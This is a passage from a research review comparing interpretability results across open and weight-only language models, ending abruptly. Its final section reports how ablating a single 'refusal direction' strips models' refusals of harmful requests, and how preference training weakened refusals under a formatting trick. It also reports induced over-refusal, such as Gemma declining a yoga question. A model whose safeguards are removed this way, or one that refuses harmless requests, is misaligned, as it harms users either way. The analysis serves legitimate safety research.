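| gpt-oss, Llama 4 | transformer | weight-only | spikes only |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | state-space model | weight-only | 100% |
| Mamba 2.8B | state-space model | partly open | 99.9% |
| Kimi Linear | mostly linear attention | weight-only | spikes only |
| xLSTM | recurrent network | partly open | spikes only |
| GloVe, FastText | word vectors | partly open | spikes only |
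| The team's transformer, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 | transformer and two linear recurrent networks | public data, released models | 70% to 85% |
| The team's LSTM | older recurrent network | public data, released models | about 0% |
| The team's word2vec and PPMI | word vectors | public data | 29%, 27% |

None of the eleven families is fully open, and the team did not test Pythia or OLMo. The team's own models come closest. They have about 300 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

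The probes could read remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10 in all eight public models. The LSTM clearly failed this test, even though it had more power at period 10 than the transformer trained on the same text. On this evidence, large language models still share readable remainders for 2, 5 and 10.

Other divisors separate the large models. For division by 3, κ was 99.8% in Llama 3 8B, 74% in Llama 3.2 3B, 34% in Llama 3.2 1B and at chance in both GPT-2 models. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, at 84%. Whether periodic number features count as general therefore depends on the test. In this sample, they are universal if the test is a spike, widespread if it is the remainder after division by 10, and rare if it is the remainder after division by 7.

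### The exception in OLMo 2

A direct cross-check on a fully open family found a model that may lack even the spikes. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, studied the embeddings of Llama 3, Microsoft's weight-only Phi 4 and OLMo 2. Their probe, built from sine and cosine waves, had to recover the exact integer from the embedding of a number outside its training set. It was highly accurate on most of the models but poor on OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the usual wave pattern.

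OLMo 2 32B is still good at arithmetic. It got 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, while OLMo 2 1B got 22% of additions wrong. A model can evidently add well without clearly periodic embeddings. It might build periodic features in later layers, which this probe did not examine. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that in Llama, periodic features of a sum begin to appear only around layer 15, at the position where the model produces its answer.

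*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, describes the representations as almost perfectly universal. It compared eight models from the same three families and found that all of them shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. But the team chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement. They also left out models above 30 billion parameters because of hardware limits, which excluded OLMo 2 32B. That model therefore remains an exception, which is a problem for Fu and colleagues' claim that spikes are universal too.

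### What makes remainders readable

Fu and colleagues trained their own models to change one factor at a time. They first kept the transformer and its optimizer fixed and changed either the training text or how much of it the model could process at once. The spikes remained after every change, but the probe scores fell after at least some of them.

| Change to training | κ for division by 10 |
|---|---|
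| None | 85.4% |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped with those from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced at random, with overall frequencies kept | about 0% |

The last row shows that frequency alone produces the spikes but not readable remainders. For facts, by contrast, a high enough co-occurrence count made a linear map very likely. The other rows point to two main sources of information. One is the text around a number, since swapping in numbers from other documents did more damage than any other change except random replacement. The other is nearby numbers, since the score rose steadily as more numbers appeared together.

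Architecture also mattered. The LSTM failed with both 12 layers and 4, so depth was not the problem. When the team added each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer, κ rose from chance to 85% for division by 2 and 39% for division by 10. The LSTM already had the spikes before this change, but variation within each group had obscured the differences between groups.

The choice of optimizer had a smaller effect, and its direction depended on the architecture. Switching from AdamW, a standard optimizer, to the newer Muon raised κ for division by 10 from 72.1% to 85.4% in the transformer and from 69.7% to 77.8% in Gated DeltaNet. In Mamba-2, it lowered κ from 80.1% to 76.7%. Two developers could therefore train on the same text and get different probe scores.

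Readable remainders may also help a model learn arithmetic. When the team fine-tuned two of these transformers on addition, the one trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement also removes everything else a model could learn about numbers from text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the remainders.

### A second route through addition

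Remainders can become readable through training on addition as well as on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems. For division by 2, 5 and 10, κ was nearly perfect under both optimizers when the numbers had up to nine digits, but it stayed near chance when the numbers and their sums were below 1,000.

The tokenizer explains the difference. It cuts long numbers into chunks of three digits, so the model has to compute each chunk of the answer as

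c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching chunks of the two numbers and the carry is 0 or 1. This is a remainder problem, and because 2, 5 and 10 all divide 1,000, solving it favours features with those periods. When each number and each sum is a single token, the model never has to compute a remainder. The team confirmed this on six-digit addition, where a tokenizer with three-digit chunks led to readable remainders and one that kept most numbers whole did not. The result also fits an earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on single-token addition and found no spikes at all.

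The periods also depend on the number base. Models trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Models trained in base 16 developed none. Fu and colleagues believe this is because remainders by 10 and 15 split into independent smaller problems (2 and 5, or 3 and 5), while 16 is a power of 2 and does not split this way.

The readable remainders in Llama 3 could come from either route, because large pretraining corpora contain both ordinary text and arithmetic.

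## Attention heads that copy and retrieve, and attention to the first token

Researchers can often tell what an attention head does from where it attends. Some heads copy text that appeared earlier, some retrieve a fact from thousands of tokens back, and many give most of their attention to the first token, which usually carries no useful information. Researchers have looked for all three patterns in both weight-only and fully open models. The main results agree, although Pythia, Mistral and OLMo 2 each looked like an exception to one result.

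### Copying tokens and copying words

The standard induction head copies one token at a time, so if a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", the head copies each piece separately. This works for any string, including nonsense. Copying token by token doesn't explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the French and English differ in both their tokens and the number of tokens.

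In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word at once. They borrowed the idea from reading researchers, who hold that people can either sound out letters or recognise the whole word. Some patients who can no longer sound out letters read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested two weight-only models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and two fully open ones, OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B.

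They found both kinds of head by patching. The clean prompt contains a run of random tokens, a name made of several tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, a line break, and the same random tokens again, followed by c₁. The corrupted prompt has different tokens before the line break, so the model has nothing to copy. The team took one head's output at the last random token of the clean prompt, just before c₁, and inserted it at the same place in the corrupted one. They then measured

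concept copying score = average of [P(c₂ with the head patched) − P(c₂ without)]

over 1,024 names. At the patched position, the next token is c₁. A head that copies one token at a time would raise the probability of c₁, so a head that raises the probability of c₂ has probably carried the whole name. For the token copying score, they replaced the name with random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

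In all four models, the heads with high token scores were mostly different from those with high concept scores. The two scores were negatively correlated in Llama 2, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and uncorrelated in Llama 3. The heads' attention patterns also fitted their proposed functions. Heads with high token scores tended to attend to the next token to copy, while heads with high concept scores tended to attend to the last token of the next word, where models often store a word's meaning.

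Single heads had tiny effects. The highest concept score in Llama 2 was a rise in probability of only 0.0011, about ten times the next highest score. Disabling many heads at once gives stronger evidence.

### Disabling the copying heads

For this test, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list to complete. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalized versions or exact copies of the words in the first, depending on the task. One version used random tokens, which a model can only copy verbatim. The team disabled the highest-scoring heads of each kind by replacing each head's output with its average over ordinary text.

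| Model | Pretraining tokens | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | nonsense copying fails, other tasks hold up | translation, synonyms and antonyms fall, exact copying holds up |
| Llama 3 8B | over 15 trillion | similar, though capitalization seems to use both kinds of head | similar |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | similar | similar, but nonsense copying also suffers |
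| Pythia 6.9B | 0.3 trillion | translation, synonyms and antonyms fall too | tasks that depend on meaning fall much more than surface tasks |

In every model, disabling concept heads hurt performance far more on tasks that depend on meaning than on surface tasks, so that part of the finding replicated. The claim that the two kinds of head work independently did not fully replicate, because translation in Pythia also depended on the token heads, and nonsense copying in OLMo 2 depended partly on the concept heads.

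Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused because Pythia was trained on so little text. OLMo 2's checkpoints offer some support for this. Some of the model's strongest concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training, which suggests they may have begun as ordinary induction heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

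Researchers could also test this directly by repeating the ablations on an OLMo 2 checkpoint from around 0.3 trillion tokens, the length of Pythia's whole training run. If translation depends on token heads there too, the amount of training probably explains the exception. If the two kinds of head are already separate, the cause is more likely to be something else in Pythia's recipe, such as its data.

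The team also disabled each model's 32 strongest token heads and asked it to repeat a sentence. Llama 2 and OLMo 2 paraphrased the sentence, keeping most of its meaning. Pythia kept the opening and made up the rest, though with only 16 heads disabled it had copied the sentence almost exactly. Disabling the same number of heads can evidently do much more damage in one model than in another, even when both have 1,024 heads.

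In the two Llama models, the team patched the outputs of concept heads from a Spanish-to-Italian translation prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese one. The models then tended to give the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese, which suggests that these heads carry meaning in a form that doesn't depend on the language. Patching a different set of heads, called function vector heads, could change the output language without changing the meaning. The team reported these translation experiments only for Llama, so it is unknown whether concept heads in OLMo 2 or Pythia are equally independent of language.

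### When induction heads form

Ordinary induction heads appear very early in training. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models on web text with different settings and recorded when the heads appeared. A simple formula fitted the results:

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

Here N is the number of training tokens at which the heads begin to form, B is the number of sequences in each weight update, and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986. The relationship held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the larger of which were Pythia models, and model size made no significant difference.

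Each Pythia training step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or roughly step 390. The formula predicts the start of the rise, which may be why its figure is lower than the 2 billion tokens at which Trott dated previous-token heads. Pythia has checkpoints on either side of this point, at steps 256 and 512. Aoyama and colleagues considered Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints for this purpose. The first-generation OLMo models have a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, and the earliest comes after about 4 billion tokens.

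Induction heads are therefore a good candidate for a general mechanism whose timing depends on the training recipe. They also need suitable training text. None formed in models that saw 16 tokens or fewer at a time, and the heads were weaker when the team chose text with fewer repeated word pairs.

### Retrieval heads

A retrieval head copies information from far back in the text to answer a question. It finds the passage relevant to the question, whereas an induction head relies on a repeated token to find what to copy. Wu and colleagues (2025) identified retrieval heads and showed that disabling them makes models much worse at recalling facts from long inputs.

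Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, looked for retrieval heads in several model families. Bayram hid a sentence containing a random five-character passphrase in a long extract from a book, then asked each model for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if its strongest attention, just before the model answered, was on the hidden sentence in more than 10% of trials. By this measure, Llama 2 7B has 42 retrieval heads, Llama 3.1 8B has 47, Qwen2.5 7B has 59 and OLMo 2 7B has 87, or between 4% and 9% of each model's heads.

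Retrieval heads matter in both OLMo 2, a fully open model, and Qwen2.5, a weight-only model. Disabling all 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 cut its accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 randomly chosen other heads had no effect. In Qwen2.5, disabling 58 retrieval heads cut accuracy to 58%, and disabling random heads again had no effect.

Bayram then asked which part of a head's computation retrieval depends on. To decide how much attention an earlier token gets, a head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from the earlier one. Most current models encode position with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each vector into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position p:

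angle of pair i = p · θ^(−2i/d)

In OLMo 2, each vector has d = 128 numbers and the base θ is 500,000. The fastest pair completes a turn in about 6 tokens, and the slowest takes more than 2 million.

Chiang and Yogatama (2025) found that retrieval depends on the slow pairs. Bayram repeated the test with more controls. Setting the 16 slowest of the 128 dimensions to zero in OLMo 2's 30 strongest retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 88.5%. Zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions, or 16 random ones, had no effect, and neither did zeroing the slowest dimensions in other heads from the same layers. Zeroing 32 slow dimensions lowered accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 98% for 32 random ones.

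Bayram's explanation is that the slow dimensions encode position over long distances. But over the 4,096 tokens of the test, OLMo 2's eight slowest dimension pairs each complete less than 1% of a turn, so they barely distinguish a nearby token from a distant one. They may instead allow the head to match content at almost any distance. Zeroing them would damage retrieval under either explanation.

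### Why Mistral seemed to be an exception

Patching 30 heads had no visible effect in Mistral 7B, a weight-only model. The difference in accuracy between zeroing slow and fast dimensions was −0.005, compared with about −0.7 in Qwen2.5 7B. The 30 heads were only 31% of Mistral's retrieval heads but nearly half of those in Qwen2.5 7B, and the effect replicated in Mistral when Bayram patched more heads. The larger Qwen model followed the same pattern.

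| Model | Retrieval heads found | Small share patched | Larger share patched | All patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | −0.005 (31%) | −0.225 (62%) | −0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 101 | −0.045 (30%) | −0.585 (50%) | −0.975 |

The likely reason is redundancy. An unpatched model gets every answer right, and if several heads can each supply the passphrase, accuracy falls only when too few of them still work. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in OLMo 2. Zeroing 16 dimensions in any one of its 30 strongest heads never changed an answer, but doing so in all 30 at once did, so testing the heads only one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.

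This makes Mistral's result at 31% a false null, meaning the test missed a real effect. To avoid this, researchers should patch the same share of the relevant heads in each model, and preferably test several shares. Bayram patched 50% of the relevant heads in each of five models. The control column gives accuracy when the same dimensions were zeroed in other heads.

| Model | Release | Effect | Control accuracy |
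|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | fully open | −0.125 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | weight-only | −0.72 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | weight-only | −0.585 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | weight-only | −0.195 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | weight-only | −0.14 | 0.00 |

The effect is negative in all five, but in Mistral's control, patching the supposedly irrelevant heads destroyed retrieval completely, which did more damage than patching the retrieval heads. This evidence alone therefore doesn't show that the effect in Mistral was specific to retrieval heads.

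Bayram traced the problem to how the heads had been identified. A stricter method measures where each head attends while the model writes out the passphrase, instead of only at the start of the answer. Patching half of the heads chosen this way reduced Mistral's accuracy to zero, while the control stayed at 100%. The false null therefore occurred because the patch covered too few heads, and many of them were probably the wrong ones.

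The sizes of these effects are much less reliable than their sign. When Bayram compared the two methods, the original method gave −0.205 for Mistral, with a control accuracy of 0.585. The table lists −0.14 and 0.00 for the same stated settings. Most of the results come from single runs, and nobody else has reproduced them. Bayram therefore claims only that the direction is the same across models. This claim is based on four model families, of which only OLMo 2 is fully open.

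Another measurement in the same study did differ between models. Bayram added up the sizes of the weights that produce each query dimension, a proposed measure of how useful that dimension is. Retrieval heads had smaller totals than other heads in Qwen2.5 and larger totals in OLMo 2, and neither Llama model showed a reliable difference. The RoPE base can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 had different results with the same base of 500,000. But zeroing the dimensions with the largest weights had no effect on retrieval in OLMo 2. A researcher who looked only at the weights would have concluded that Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 retrieve information differently, even though the interventions suggest that both depend on slow dimensions.

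### Retrieval heads during OLMo 2's training

OLMo 2's checkpoints allowed Bayram to count retrieval heads at 45 points in pretraining, from 84 billion to 3.9 trillion tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2 trillion tokens, then rose roughly 3.5-fold to between 300 and 449, apart from a brief drop to 112. Bayram concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly.

The data support a weaker conclusion, because about 100 heads already met the definition at the earliest checkpoint, 2% of the way through the run. Retrieval heads of some kind therefore form much earlier than the jump. The finished model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads, depending on the lengths of text used to detect them. Either midtraining removed most of the new heads or the two sets of counts are not comparable.

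The counts are also based only on where heads attend. To find out whether the jump matters for retrieval, researchers could disable the heads at checkpoints before and after 2 trillion tokens and compare how much accuracy drops. Even then, a single training run could not show whether the timing comes from OLMo 2's data, its learning-rate schedule or chance.

### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when no token it can attend to is useful. Many heads then put most of that weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. The first token is often a beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that the tokenizer places before the text.

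Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing. One head in Gemma 7B responds strongly when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token. The vector it copies from that token is very small, so the head adds little to the result. Without this option, every head in every layer would keep blending information from different tokens, and the tokens' representations would become too similar. Consistent with this, when the team changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence token.

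"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" measures attention sinks by the sink rate, the share of all heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. At a strict threshold of 0.8, the rate was 46% in Llama 3.1 8B, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. The paper's theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models, but outsiders can't tell whether other differences in training contributed to the increase.

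To separate the causes, the team trained Llama-style models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens each. They varied whether a beginning-of-sequence token always came first and whether tokens could attend to earlier documents packed into the same training sequence. The table uses a threshold of 0.3, so its rates are not comparable with those for Llama 3.1.

| Attention in training | Beginning-of-sequence token in training | Input when tested | Sink rate | Loss |
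|---|---|---|---|---|
| across documents | not fixed in first place | text only | 65.15% | 2.70 |
| across documents | not fixed in first place | token and text | 65.10% | 2.69 |
| across documents | always first | token and text | 90.84% | 2.69 |
| across documents | always first | text only | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| within documents | none | text only | 28.23% | 2.67 |
| within documents | before each document | token and text | 83.33% | 2.67 |
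| within documents | before each document | text only | 50.24% | 2.68 |
| within documents | always first | token and text | 90.56% | 2.67 |
| within documents | always first | text only | 0.00% | 7.78 |

Every training setup produced sinks, so the mechanism looks general, at least among small models of this design. The setup determined how strong the sinks were and what they depended on. When the team removed the special token from the input of a model trained with that token always first, the sinks vanished and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. Perplexity, which is e raised to the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens, rose from about 15 to about 1,900.

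A researcher who tested one of these models on plain text would find almost no attention sinks and could easily report another false null, although the model has sinks in more than 90% of its heads under normal conditions. Researchers comparing models therefore need to format each model's input as its developers did in training. With a weight-only release, they may have to infer the format from how the model behaves.

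### Massive activations

Attention sinks often occur together with massive activations, which are a few extremely large numbers in a model's activation vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) loosely defines an activation as massive if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median, and later work has adopted this definition. In one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. No more than four of about 40,000 activations qualified, always in the same two dimensions and at either the first token or the first full stop or line break.

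The values of massive activations barely change with the input. When Sun and colleagues replaced these values with their averages, Llama 2 7B performed as before, but when they set the values to zero, its average score on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. In the layers after the massive activations appear, most attention goes to the tokens that carry them. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model uses the massive activations as constants and that these activations concentrate attention on those tokens.

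Most of their tests left out the beginning-of-sequence token. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran a wider range of models with and without it in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*. The table shows some of their results, measured by perplexity on Wikipedia text. For the last column, they kept the token but set the massive activations to zero where these first appeared.

| Model | With the token | Without the token | With the token, massive activations zeroed |
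|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.1 | 101.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.6 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 | 172.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 14.4 | 5.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 5.12 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 5.00 | 26 million |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 7.14 | 7.10 | 15,550 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | 5.73 | none found |

Of the families compared here, only Gemma depends on the beginning-of-sequence token. Without it, the first-generation and Gemma 2 models had no massive activations, and their predictions became much worse. Gemma 3 still had massive activations, though smaller ones, and its predictions usually worsened less. The older models behave much like the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the token always first. Google may have trained Gemma the same way, but this comparison can't prove it.

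Losing the massive activations doesn't fully explain the damage from removing the token. In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing those activations raised perplexity only from 6.38 to 7.09, while removing the token raised it to 122.6. The token seems to have some other function in this model, unless later layers restore the zeroed activations.

Rohweder and colleagues probably ran into a related problem in Qwen3 8B, where a line break at the start of the prompt nearly doubled their correlation. A difference in how two models treat the first token can distort even a comparison that isn't about attention.

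### Two OLMo models that disagree

The table includes two fully open OLMo models. The July 2024 model has massive activations and, like Llama 2, cannot work without them. OLMo 2 7B, which the same institute released a few months later, has none by this definition, with or without the beginning-of-sequence token. A cross-check of whether the Llama finding is general would therefore give opposite results depending on which OLMo model was used.

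One possible cause is normalization, the rescaling step in each layer. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues moved it from the input of each attention and MLP part to the output, which limits how much a part can add to the vector at once. Owen and colleagues provide some indirect support: they trained 1-billion-parameter Llama-style models and found that replacing the normalization layers with a different function reduced the largest activation from 1,416 to 47. But Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalize both inputs and outputs and still have massive activations, so normalizing outputs can't be the whole explanation. OLMo 2's data and other training details also changed.

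OLMo 2 may still have attention sinks. After Owen and colleagues eliminated the massive activations in the 1-billion-parameter models, attention stayed concentrated on a few tokens, although less strongly with the replacement function. So massive activations do not seem necessary for sinks, at least in that design. Measuring the sink rate in both OLMo models would show whether the same holds for them.

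Finding the cause of the difference would take new training runs. The code and data for both models are public, so researchers could train small versions that differ only in where normalization takes place. They could also use early checkpoints of Pythia, which Owen and colleagues did not test, to check whether massive activations appear before, after or at the same time as attention sinks.

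## Directions for harmfulness and refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction strongly influences whether a model refuses. Other researchers have since looked for this direction in OLMo to find out where it comes from. Refusal also affects other findings, including findings about models' reports of their internal states.

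The direction is the usual difference between two averages:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the average activation over harmful or harmless instructions. Arditi and colleagues found that removing this direction from a model's activations made it refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

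The finding held in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The Qwen and Yi models had learned to refuse through fine-tuning and the others through preference optimization, so the direction isn't specific to either method. But all 13 models are weight-only.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Harmful prompts differ from harmless ones both in what they ask for and in whether the model is about to refuse them, so the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets could reflect harmfulness or refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

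The study compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, a few fixed tokens that follow every instruction. The most informative prompts were those the models handled wrongly. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that a model accepted resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that a model refused showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore mainly track harm, and those at the second mainly track the decision to refuse.

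Zhao and colleagues then computed a direction at each position. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Adding either one could make a model refuse, so refusals alone could not show whether their functions differed. The team instead asked the models whether an instruction could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless instructions, where the normal answer is "No", adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

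The harmfulness directions also varied by kind of harm, while the refusal directions were similar across all kinds. A model can therefore have one main refusal direction and several harmfulness directions.

### The refusal direction in OLMo

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looked for the refusal direction in five checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B: the base, SFT and DPO models, an RLVR model and the final Instruct model. The four later checkpoints refused nearly all of 60 harmful prompts, and removing the direction made them refuse fewer. The effect was smaller in the SFT model than in the later ones, but the direction hardly changed after SFT. The central part of the 2024 finding therefore replicates in a fully open model.

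Removing the direction had almost no effect in the base model. This is weak evidence that the base model lacks the direction, because the model rarely refuses in the first place and its refusal rate could not have fallen much.

Rosser and Lee's *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* provides better evidence that SFT teaches refusal. They fine-tuned the midtrained OLMo 3 7B on a 1% sample of its published SFT data, about 25,000 documents, training only a small set of added weights. They then tried to remove seven behaviours by retraining without the documents most likely to have caused each one. Refusal was the only behaviour this clearly reduced. Training on only coding problems or only reasoning problems did not increase refusal, but adding the deleted documents to the coding data did. Refusal in this model evidently depends on a particular part of the SFT data.

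Labunets also proposes a reason why refusal depends so heavily on one direction, which is that refusals in training data tend to start with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each training example raises the probability of its own first token. If all the refusals share a first token, these updates push the activations in similar directions. Labunets measured how widely the updates spread using the stable rank, which for the first tokens themselves is simply

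stable rank = 1 / f

where f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 if every refusal starts the same way and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common.

To test this, Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo 2 1B Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using from 1 to 16 different opening phrases for the refusals. With more varied openings, the refusal signal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction had less effect. If the same holds for full-scale training, the refusal direction may appear in 13 weight-only models partly because their developers all trained them on similar apologies. So far, the evidence for this explanation comes from small fine-tuning runs on one 1-billion-parameter model.

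### Probes that work on an untrained model

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (2026), a forum post they describe as an exploratory research report, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions throughout the training of OLMo 3 7B. They used 39 checkpoints, from the randomly initialized model to the final Instruct model, and seven categories of harm: discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. For each category, they computed the difference between the average layer 15 activations on 1,000 harmful prompts and on 1,000 harmless ones.

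They first used each direction as a probe, scoring new prompts by how far their activations lay along it. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. AUROC is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for guessing.

The probes scored close to 1 on the randomly initialized model, even though it had learned nothing about harm. This is possible because even an untrained model gives each token its own vector. If "steal" is common in the harmful prompts and rare in the harmless ones, the average activations will differ, and the direction will partly detect the word "steal".

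Maruyama and Pace then tried to remove such cues from the test prompts.

| Test prompts | AUROC at or near initialization |
|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets | close to 1 |
| The same prompts, reworded with different vocabulary | about 0.6 to 0.8 for some categories, still close to 1 for violence and privacy |
| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with the same structure | close to 0.5 |
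| Harmful prompts and harmless versions with a different structure | above 0.5 again at some early checkpoints |

The matched prompts in the third row keep the form of a harmful request but change its content, as in "Explain how to pick a pocket" and "Explain how to sew a pocket". On these prompts, the score started near chance and rose fairly steadily over training, as expected for something a model learns. When the harmless versions were also rephrased, the probe could again rely on differences in sentence structure.

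The matched prompts come from *False Sense of Security* (2025), in which Wang and colleagues tested probes for harmful input on trained models. In one set of results, the probes correctly classified at least 99% of the original prompts but only 18% to 37% of the harmless versions. The probes had mostly learned the form of the instruction and certain trigger words.

These results make probe-only replications hard to trust. If a harmfulness probe scores 0.95 on Llama, OLMo and an untrained model, the agreement between Llama and OLMo shows only that both received the same words. The spikes in number embeddings have a similar weakness. A probe result therefore needs an untrained baseline, matched prompts and preferably an intervention. Anyone can build the baseline without a fully open release by filling Llama's published architecture with random weights.

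Maruyama and Pace also repeated the test 20 times with randomly assigned labels. The average score was 0.51, as expected, but individual runs varied widely at later checkpoints. A single high score can therefore occur by chance, even in a trained model.

### Seven kinds of harm in OLMo 3

The seven directions were related but never merged into one. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug abuse stayed close together throughout training. Privacy was the furthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions differ between categories.

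However, some of this arrangement was already visible at initialization, so part of it must come from the wording of the prompts. The harmless prompts also all came from Alpaca, a single set of ordinary instructions, so any general difference between Alpaca and the harmful prompts, such as their style, would appear in all seven directions. Repeating the comparison with matched prompts would give stronger evidence for separate kinds of harm.

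The directions from early and middle pretraining were similar to one another, those from late pretraining formed a second group, and those from after SFT formed a third. The largest single change in every category was between the base model and the SFT model, and the new directions largely persisted through DPO to the final model. Maruyama and Pace did not know how many training steps separate the base and SFT checkpoints, so they could not compare the speed of this change with earlier ones.

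They then steered the finished Instruct model with directions from six points in training. An AI judge recorded how often the model refused to answer a balanced mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of them.

| Source of the direction | Effect on the Instruct model |
|---|---|
| Earliest checkpoints | incoherent text, or no reliable control of refusal |
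| Pretraining from about step 100,000 | modest, predictable changes in refusal |
| Post-training | large increases in refusal from small amounts of steering |

A direction from pretraining can therefore influence refusal in the finished model, even though the base model has had no SFT. One explanation is that pretraining teaches the model to distinguish harmful requests and SFT then connects this distinction to refusing. This would also explain why Labunets found no working refusal direction in the base model of OLMo 2. The pretraining directions had a modest effect, which agrees with Du (2025). *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that refusal directions from base models transferred poorly to post-trained models, while truthfulness directions transferred well.

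Steering towards harmfulness sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, but steering away from it lowered refusals only slightly. Maruyama and Pace suggest that harmfulness is only one of the inputs to refusal, and acknowledge that the refusal rate is an indirect measure of harmfulness. The difference may also be partly due to the baseline refusal rate of 31%, which can rise by 69 points but fall by only 31. Nobody has yet reported results from asking OLMo 3 Zhao and colleagues' question about harm, which would test the distinction between harmfulness and refusal more directly.

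Together, the OLMo results support the claim that a single direction has a strong causal effect on refusal after post-training, but they don't support treating that direction as the model's only representation of harm.

### Tracing a weakened refusal to preference data

Post-training can also weaken refusals. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) traced one such change in OLMo 2 7B to its training data. The SFT model refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction. The DPO model still refused the plain requests but often complied when they included the instruction. On one example, compliance rose from 0% before DPO to 95% after. Compliance also rose sharply across 120 prompts from real users, and the effect was stronger in the 32B model.

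OLMo 2's DPO data contain about 378,000 pairs of answers. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri represented both the change in behaviour and each training pair as a vector:

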